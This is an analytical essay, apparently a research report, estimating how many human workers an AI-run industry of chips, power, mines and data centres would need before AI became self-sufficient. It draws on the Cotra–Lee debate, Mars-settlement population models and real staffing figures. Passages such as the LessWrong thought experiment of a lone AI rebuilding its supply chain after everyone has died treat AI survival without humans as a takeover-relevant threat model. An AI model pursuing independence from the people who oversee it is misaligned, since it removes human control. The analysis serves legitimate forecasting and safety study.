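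At Binder's prices, a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. It would therefore have to last roughly 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work, to pay for itself. A robot that failed permanently after one week would have done only about $5,000 worth of work.

Without trade, the important figure would be how many hours of work it takes to replace a robot. Suppose building one takes 1,000 hours of robot labour, including mining and factory upkeep. If robots lasted 1,000 working hours on average, they would spend all their time replacing themselves and have none left for power plants or chips. If they lasted 10,000 hours, replacement would take a tenth of their time. Nobody has measured the real number of hours, because people still do much of the work.

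Lee's pessimism comes partly from reporting on simpler robots. About six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see delivery robots made by Starship, a company unrelated to SpaceX's rocket. The robots were wheeled boxes that delivered lunch at four miles an hour, and they worked well enough that he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin profit margins held it back. He also mentions Waymo's self-driving cars, which handled 99 per cent of situations correctly ten years ago, but getting them to handle the rest took an unpredictable amount of time.

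Even after someone builds a humanoid with all the necessary abilities, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. His median forecast for self-sufficient AI is 50 years. He puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

Cotra's shorter forecast does not rely entirely on humanoids, because she thinks very capable AI systems might instead develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that enough intelligent AI systems would probably find a way to replace human physical labor, but thinks an entirely new technology could take decades to develop.

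### What chipmakers know but have not written down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine, and AI systems might lack it too.

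Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AI systems to do this work by then, because automating it would be profitable. She adds that systems with more general intelligence might also learn it by reading textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error.

Lee is less sure about the profits. He expects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work, and that they keep their remaining staff partly because machines break down at night and someone has to know how to fix them. Replacing those people would save their salaries but might not make the factory run much faster. Cotra answers that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helped TSMC open new factories would be valuable. Lee agrees, but he suspects that the limit on expansion is the difficulty of passing on expertise.

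The incentive is weaker further up the supply chain. Collier notes that the industry relies on thousands of component parts, and companies may have little reason to train an AI to make each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these jobs together, much as language models learned to write code, compose essays and answer history questions at about the same time. Her forecast therefore depends heavily on robots that can learn an unfamiliar job with little training.

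The blogger dnhkng argues in *The Silicon Leash* that tacit knowledge is a major reason even a superintelligent AI would depend on human chipmakers for at least 10 to 20 years. TSMC and its rival Samsung use the same lithography machines, but by the blog's figures, more than 90 per cent of TSMC's most advanced chips worked in 2025, compared with about 50 per cent of Samsung's. TSMC also sends the engineers for its Arizona factory to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months of training.

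This gap matters a lot to companies competing for customers, but much less to an industry that only has to survive. With a yield of 50 per cent instead of 90, a factory would have to process 1.8 times as many wafers to get the same number of working chips. But Samsung still has thousands of experienced engineers, and a factory that restarted with only manuals might at first produce no working chips. AI systems would at least have to learn each skill only once, an advantage that Metzger and colleagues see in robots.

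### Rebuilding from a few solar-powered machines

The arguments so far are about keeping a large industry running, but commenters on Steven Byrnes's LessWrong post *Foom & Doom 1* have also debated whether an AI could start again with almost nothing. A sceptic argued that robots and chips would soon stop working without human industry, and that AI systems might then be unable to keep producing robots for at least 300 to 3,000 years.

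Another commenter replied with a thought experiment in which everyone has died, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on a single chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can copy itself, and the robots can build more robots from scavenged parts. The commenter asked what would break within weeks or months, since solar panels can work for 30 years and chips can last for decades if kept clean and cool.

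The sceptic answered that the power grid would collapse within days, but overlooked that the solar panel made the grid unnecessary. Some home solar systems shut down when the grid fails, though a good engineer could probably work around this with car batteries and ordinary electrical parts. The sceptic then conceded that such an AI could rebuild its supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

The concession holds only if a single chip can run such a capable AI, but the sceptic expected the first transformative systems to need much more computing power. If each copy required thousands of chips, the AI would need a working data centre from the first day, and one more chip would not be enough to run another copy. The two robots would also have to be skilled enough to repair each other, and losing both in one accident would end the attempt.

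In a similar exchange, a commenter doubted that they could survive for more than a few years and eventually make new GPUs, even controlling 10,000 robots. Someone replied that a survivor would inherit all the equipment on Earth and might not need new chips for a very long time. Settlers on Mars, by contrast, would have no abandoned cities to search for parts. Inheriting so much equipment also helps to explain why these commenters give chips a lifetime of decades while AI Impacts gives GPUs five to seven years. Chips that sit unused in a warehouse, or run well below their normal temperature, may last much longer than chips in a busy data centre.

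Scavenging would still only postpone the need to make chips, but a large enough store could give the AI systems decades to learn how to make replacements. For example, a hypothetical store of ten million spare chips, used at a rate of 100,000 a year, would last 100 years if the chips never deteriorated, and about 52 years if half of the unused ones failed every 30 years. A growing population would run out sooner.

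The commenter who proposed the thought experiment also thinks chip-making could be much simpler, because companies have designed today's supply chain to be cheap at large scale. One alternative is electron-beam lithography, which draws the pattern on a chip with a beam of electrons. It can draw finer details than ASML's best machines, and the commenter considers it far easier to build, but it is too slow for ordinary mass production. An AI with no competitors could fill warehouses with millions of these machines. This argument is like Salotti's case for simple technology and has a similar drawback, since the machines would need power, parts and repairs.

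If the sceptic's concession is correct, an AI might be able to survive without people long before present-day industry could run without them. Today's data centres and chip factories may need tens of millions of people to keep running at their present scale, while a small group of AI systems with good robots and plenty of abandoned equipment might need none. Such a group could meet Cotra's definition, which sets no minimum size or growth rate. But it would have to learn every missing skill before the equipment wore out, and AI Impacts' warning about relying on untested skills would still apply.

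### What Cotra and Lee would watch for

Cotra would like someone to map the whole process of making and running AI systems, recording which steps people do and which robots do. The map would show how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and researchers could update it over time. If her forecast is right, specialised or general-purpose machines should take over more of these steps in the next few years.

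Lee focuses more on humanoids, because specialised robots could spread widely and still leave people with the last 1 per cent of the work. He would track how many humanoids are built, what they can do, and especially what they cost to buy and repair. If their numbers rose rapidly, he would conclude that self-sufficient AI could come relatively soon, even if the robots were not very good.

Cotra would also track improvements in robot hands, and asks whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be making it cheaply. If general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer.

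## Applying the settlement calculations to an AI-run industry

Cotra's map of the AI supply chain, which nobody has drawn yet, would have to show how many people work at each step. Without it, the methods behind the Mars estimates can still show what the minimum number of people depends on. The calculations here are illustrations. They assume that AI does all the planning, design and supervision, and that people do only the physical work that machines cannot. Neither Salotti nor Stross has applied his method to an AI-run industry.

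### Hours left over after survival

Salotti's 110 settlers could not run a data centre. At that population his working-time budget only just balances, so every hour that anyone can work goes towards survival. To run an industry as well, a population must satisfy

*N × (w − u) ≥ C*

*N* is the population, *w* is the hours the average person can work in a year, and *u* is the hours of upkeep, the work of keeping that person alive. *C* is the core work, the hours a year it takes to run the mines, power plants, chip factories and data centres.

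Salotti's average settler has 3,835 hours available per Earth year. Recreation takes two hours a day, and washing and similar care might take another. Each person needs this time regardless of the group's size, so subtracting it leaves *w* at about 2,740 hours. In a settlement of 110 people, upkeep takes all of those hours. If the sharing exponent is 0.5, upkeep per person falls with the square root of the population, so 1,000 people need about 910 hours each. The remaining 1,830 hours per person add up to about 915 full-time jobs of 2,000 hours a year.

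| Population | Upkeep per person, hours a year | Spare hours per person | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2,740 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 2,030 | 710 | 71 |
| 500 | 1,285 | 1,455 | 364 |
| 1,000 | 910 | 1,830 | 915 |
| 10,000 | 290 | 2,450 | 12,300 |

The last row has more jobs than people because each working adult puts in about 70 hours a week, including housework and child care. The result also depends on how well people share. With an exponent of 0.3, 1,000 people could fill only about 660 jobs.

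Upkeep should be lower on Earth, where nobody has to make air, melt ice for water or grow food in pressurised greenhouses. If these advantages halved upkeep, the smallest group that could survive would fall from 110 to about 28, but the number of jobs 1,000 people could fill would rise only from 915 to about 1,140. Even if upkeep took no time at all, they could fill at most 1,370. Easier conditions therefore help a small group much more than a large one, which already spends most of its hours on other things.

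The core work is a bigger problem because Salotti keeps his settlement small by giving up computers, which an AI-run industry cannot do. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites the OECD's finding that making semiconductors can involve more than 1,000 process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. The factories and data centres also need power plants and a grid, which have their own supply chains.

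The industry also could not close its chip plants and reopen them when it ran short of chips. A new plant typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With the six-year average chip life assumed earlier, the industry would lose about 40 per cent of its chips during a three-year build and about 57 per cent during a five-year one.

With ordinary working hours, a large industry needs a larger population than Salotti's budget implies. In the earlier illustration of a mild environment, each resident has 400 hours a year to spare. A full-time core job therefore uses the spare hours of five residents, so a million such jobs would need a population of five million.

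### What AI expertise replaces

Stross's argument, put as a formula, gave a population of 20 million, assuming 20,000 specialities, 500 specialists in each, and half the population working. AI could supply most of the knowledge. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that expert-level AI running on OpenAI's computers could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers. The estimate divides the roughly ten trillion tokens (small pieces of text) that the company could generate in a day by the 50,000 to 5 million tokens that a researcher's day of work might take.

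Stross's 20,000 fields would have 10 million specialists in total. The middle estimate of 20 million AI researchers is twice that, and even the lowest estimate would provide 100 for each field. These estimates assume that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current systems. If it cost ten times as much, the lowest estimate might provide only ten for each field, but that would probably still be enough to preserve the knowledge.

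Suppose AI supplies all knowledge except tacit knowledge, such as how a seal feels when it is seated properly. Suppose also that five people remain in each field that needs practised manual skill, so that someone can always do the job and train a successor.

| Share of the 20,000 fields that need practised hands | Population, with half the people working |
|---|---|
| All | 200,000 |
| One in ten | 20,000 |
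| One in a hundred | 2,000 |

These populations could preserve the skills, but many of them would be far too small to do the work. Even if an AI can supply the knowledge to rewind a motor, someone still has to rewind it, and five people may not be enough for a thousand motors.

Actual staffing suggests a much smaller saving. At the end of 2025, TSMC had 90,557 employees: 44,690 professionals, 9,582 managers, 11,368 clerks and assistant engineers, and 24,917 technicians. If AI replaced everyone except the technicians, the workforce would shrink by a factor of 3.6. The true factor may be lower, because some engineers presumably also work on the machines.

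The saving would be even smaller in energy. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), more than half of energy workers have applied technical jobs, such as electrician, pipefitter or power-line worker. The agency finds that current uses of AI do little to reduce the need for these workers, because most of their tasks are manual. Replacing all the other workers would therefore cut the workforce by less than half.

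If an AI speaking through an earpiece doubled the remaining workers' output, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest, the total reduction would be about sevenfold at TSMC and no more than fourfold in energy. The table above shows reductions of 100-fold to 10,000-fold from the original 20 million, but it is a poor guide to how quickly a real workforce would shrink because it counts only the people needed to preserve each skill.

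It is unclear how much practical skill an earpiece can replace. TSMC plans its training around a rule of thumb that people learn 70 per cent from experience, 20 per cent from feedback and guidance, and 10 per cent from courses. These percentages are not measurements, but if they are roughly right, a new technician would still have to learn most of the job from experience even if AI took over the guidance and the courses.

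Data centres are a small test case for the formula. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, identified more than 230 specialist jobs in designing, building and running them, according to Digiworld's *Report reveals data centre staffing challenge*. At 500 people per speciality, data centres alone would need a population of 230,000. At five per speciality, they would need 2,300, and fewer if AI did the design work.

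### Workers at scattered sites

A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 workers at 40 hours each. If an AI-run industry had 10,000 sites with one such post each, it would need 42,000 workers, not counting anyone who supported them. Turyshev's figure of 4.87 workers per post, which allows for holidays and illness, raises this to about 49,000.

Mining alone could account for 10,000 sites. ICMM (2025), an international association of mining companies, has counted 15,188 mines and processing facilities. CIM Magazine reports that the public version of ICMM's data lists 8,508 operational ones. Staffing one post at every site would take about 36,000 workers on the lower count and 64,000 on the higher.

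An industry that existed only to support AI could close most of these sites. Coal mines make up 43 per cent of the total, and other sources of power could replace them. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) finds that data centres could account for 2 per cent of world demand for copper and silicon, and more than a tenth of demand for gallium. ICMM's sites produce 47 commodities. Keeping two sites for each would leave 94, and filling one post at each site would take about 400 workers. Power lines and robots would need metal too, so 94 is probably too few, but the number of essential mines could be far below 10,000.

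The later stages of production are also fairly concentrated. Globaia's interactive map of the AI supply chain shows 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of these stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Staffing one post at each of the 109 stages would take about 460 workers. A real stage may include dozens of factories, each with hundreds of posts, so assessing Lee's argument about scattered work requires counting posts as well as places.

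If each of the 10,000 sites needed only two hours of human work a day and the work could wait for a visiting crew, 3,500 full-time workers could do it. If the crews spent half their time travelling, the total would be 7,000. An industry could therefore need 7,000 people or 42,000, depending on whether its machines can stop safely until a crew arrives.

Scattering the workers also makes them harder to support. Four workers and four dependents at a remote mine would have few people to share the upkeep. In Salotti's model, a group of eight on Mars would need about 10,000 hours of upkeep per person a year, which is more than the 8,766 hours in a year. Living at a mine on Earth would be much easier, but the residents would still rely on a larger town for food, medicine and schools. The drivers and mechanics who connected them to that town would be as essential as the miners.

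### The last 1 per cent of a large industry

Even if machines do nearly all the work, the number of people needed depends on the total amount of work. Suppose an industry requires the equivalent of 50 million full-time jobs. If people do 1 per cent of the work, they fill 500,000 jobs. If they do 0.01 per cent, they fill 5,000, which is only half a worker per site if the industry has 10,000 sites. Keeping someone present at every site at all times would require 42,000 workers.

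Epoch AI estimates that factories making 10 million humanoid robots a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers if they were staffed like today's car and battery factories. That output would maintain a fleet of 100 million robots if each lasted ten years. The table shows how many workers would still be needed if machines did 99 per cent of the factory work.

| Robot fleet | New robots a year | People in the factories |
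|---|---|---|
| 100 million, lasting ten years | 10 million | 400 to 1,200 |
| 100 million, lasting one year | 100 million | 4,000 to 12,000 |
| 100 million, lasting ten years and doubling in a year | 110 million | 4,400 to 13,200 |
| 10 billion, lasting ten years | 1 billion | 40,000 to 120,000 |

In the last row, growth offsets the whole saving from automation. None of the rows includes the people who make motors, gears and batteries, or who build the factories.

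The third row follows from the renewal condition with growth. A fleet that doubles in a year has to make 100 million additional robots as well as 10 million replacements, which takes 11 times as much human work as keeping the fleet at its present size. An AI-run industry could therefore depend less on people by growing more slowly or not at all. If it stopped growing, it would not be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, but it might last until better robots were available.

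### Workers for generations or for ten years

If people had to fill those 10,000 posts indefinitely, the work would take about 88 million hours a year. At 400 spare hours per resident, that would require a population of about 220,000, including children, teachers, doctors and farmers. Producing the residents' household goods could also add as few as 2,500 people for 5,000 simple products, or as many as 250,000 for 50,000 complicated ones, on the assumptions of the earlier table. Robots could do some of that work too.

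Recruitment would be demanding. If people live to 80, about 2,750 of the 220,000 turn 20 each year. With careers of 40 years, replacing the 42,000 core workers takes 1,050 recruits a year, or 38 per cent of that age group. With Stross's average career of 25 years, it takes 1,680, or 61 per cent.

TSMC is an example of this replacement rate at a growing company. It hired more than 9,200 people in 2025 and its workforce grew by 6,732, so roughly 2,500 of the recruits replaced people who had left. Those replacements equal only 3 per cent of the staff, but the average employee is 36, and most retirements are still to come. In June 2026 the company's chairman, C. C. Wei, said he worried that Taiwan's low birth rate would leave too few engineers and technicians, Focus Taiwan reported.

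In advanced economies, the energy industry has 2.4 workers nearing retirement for every one under 25, according to the IEA. The agency expects two out of three energy workers hired worldwide between now and 2035 to replace someone who is retiring. About 60 per cent of the companies it surveyed reported a shortage of workers, even with the whole world to recruit from.

A workforce that had to last only until robots replaced it could do without children and schools, and without recruits if it started with extra people. In Stross's example of 500 specialists, 20 leave each year, so 300 remain after ten years and 100 after 20. An industry losing the same share of its original workforce each year would have to start with 70,000 workers to have 42,000 left after ten years, or 210,000 to have 42,000 left after 20. After 25 years nobody would be left, unless the workers had been unusually young at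 the start. These totals leave out the people who would provide food and medical care. With them included, the temporary workforce for a 20-year wait would be no smaller than the permanent population of 220,000.

The length of the wait would depend on what robots can do. Epoch AI estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027, it thinks factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Either rate would easily supply enough robots to replace 42,000 workers, so if an industry needs only tens of thousands of people, the robots' ability matters more than how many factories can make. Replacing 30 million workers one for one would take three to six years at the higher rate and 10 to 20 at the lower, and longer if the robots wore out quickly.

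### Current staffing figures

A real estimate would begin with the number of people who now work in chip plants, power plants, mines and data centres. The best single figure for chips is TSMC's total of 90,557 employees, including researchers and head-office staff, or roughly 6,000 for each of its fifteen or so wafer plants. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, and an AI-run industry could manage with far fewer products. The company's plants can process more than 17 million wafers a year, about 190 per employee. At that ratio, an industry that needed a million wafers a year would employ about 5,300 people. The true number would be higher, because research and process engineering do not shrink in proportion to output. Memory makers and the suppliers of chemicals and machines would add many more people.

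Employment figures for electricity are broader. The IEA counts 22.6 million people worldwide in generation, grids and storage, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*. Many of them are building new solar farms and power lines rather than running existing ones. To find out how many people AI depends on, researchers would need staff numbers for individual power stations and grid control rooms, and the share of the stations' output that goes to data centres.

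Mining has the weakest data. ICMM counts sites but not workers. Mining Weekly's *Artisanal and small-scale mining workforce has tripled from 2001* reports at least 44.75 million people in small-scale mining, often working with hand tools. An industrial mine needs far fewer people per tonne, so that total would be a bad guide to what an AI-run industry requires.

Estimates for data centres are much better, although they differ by a factor of 20. JLARC, which conducts research for Virginia's legislature, reported in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre had about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. Lightcast's *Data Centers and the Local Workforce* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 400 permanent staff. Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* reports that Google expects 200 staff at a 500-megawatt campus in Kansas City and Microsoft expects about 800 at two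 new centres in Wisconsin.

The highest figure comes from Pitcock (2026) at the software company Oracle, whose *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* puts the usual number at more than 1,000 per site. Oracle has a reason to emphasise local jobs, but its AI campuses are also much larger than the buildings JLARC described. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* finds that a county typically gains only 100 to 200 jobs in total after its first large data centre opens.

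Data centres need construction workers as well as permanent staff. Oracle says more than 8,000 construction workers have helped to build its site in Abilene, Texas. If each worked there for a year and the site needed rebuilding every 20 years, construction would amount to 400 permanent jobs, twice the number Google expects at its campus. These workers would be hard to replace. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* argues that shortages of electricians, pipefitters and welders limit the growth of data centres as much as chips and power do. More than half of the operators who answered the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* had trouble finding qualified staff.

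The available figures allow a rough and very incomplete total. This assumes that AI data centres use 100 gigawatts, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

| Part of the industry | Workers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and the machines that print them | 130,000 | All employees of TSMC and ASML |
| Data centres | 40,000 to 100,000 | 200 people per 500 megawatts, or 1,000 per gigawatt |
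| Electricity | About 680,000 | 3 per cent of the world's electricity workers |

That comes to around 900,000 people. With five residents for each core job, the population would be about 4.5 million. This total excludes mines, memory chips, chemicals, construction and shipping, so Cotra's guess of tens of millions is plausible for the present industry. The total could also be too high in places, since TSMC and ASML serve many customers outside AI.

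Researchers would need to fill in the missing industries and also record, for each site, how many hours people work with their hands, how long each task can wait, and how much of the product goes to AI. In a debate with Lee, Cotra asked whether AI needed a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Headcounts alone cannot answer that question, because a power station with 100 employees might need all of them every day, or it might run for a month with two people who could follow instructions.
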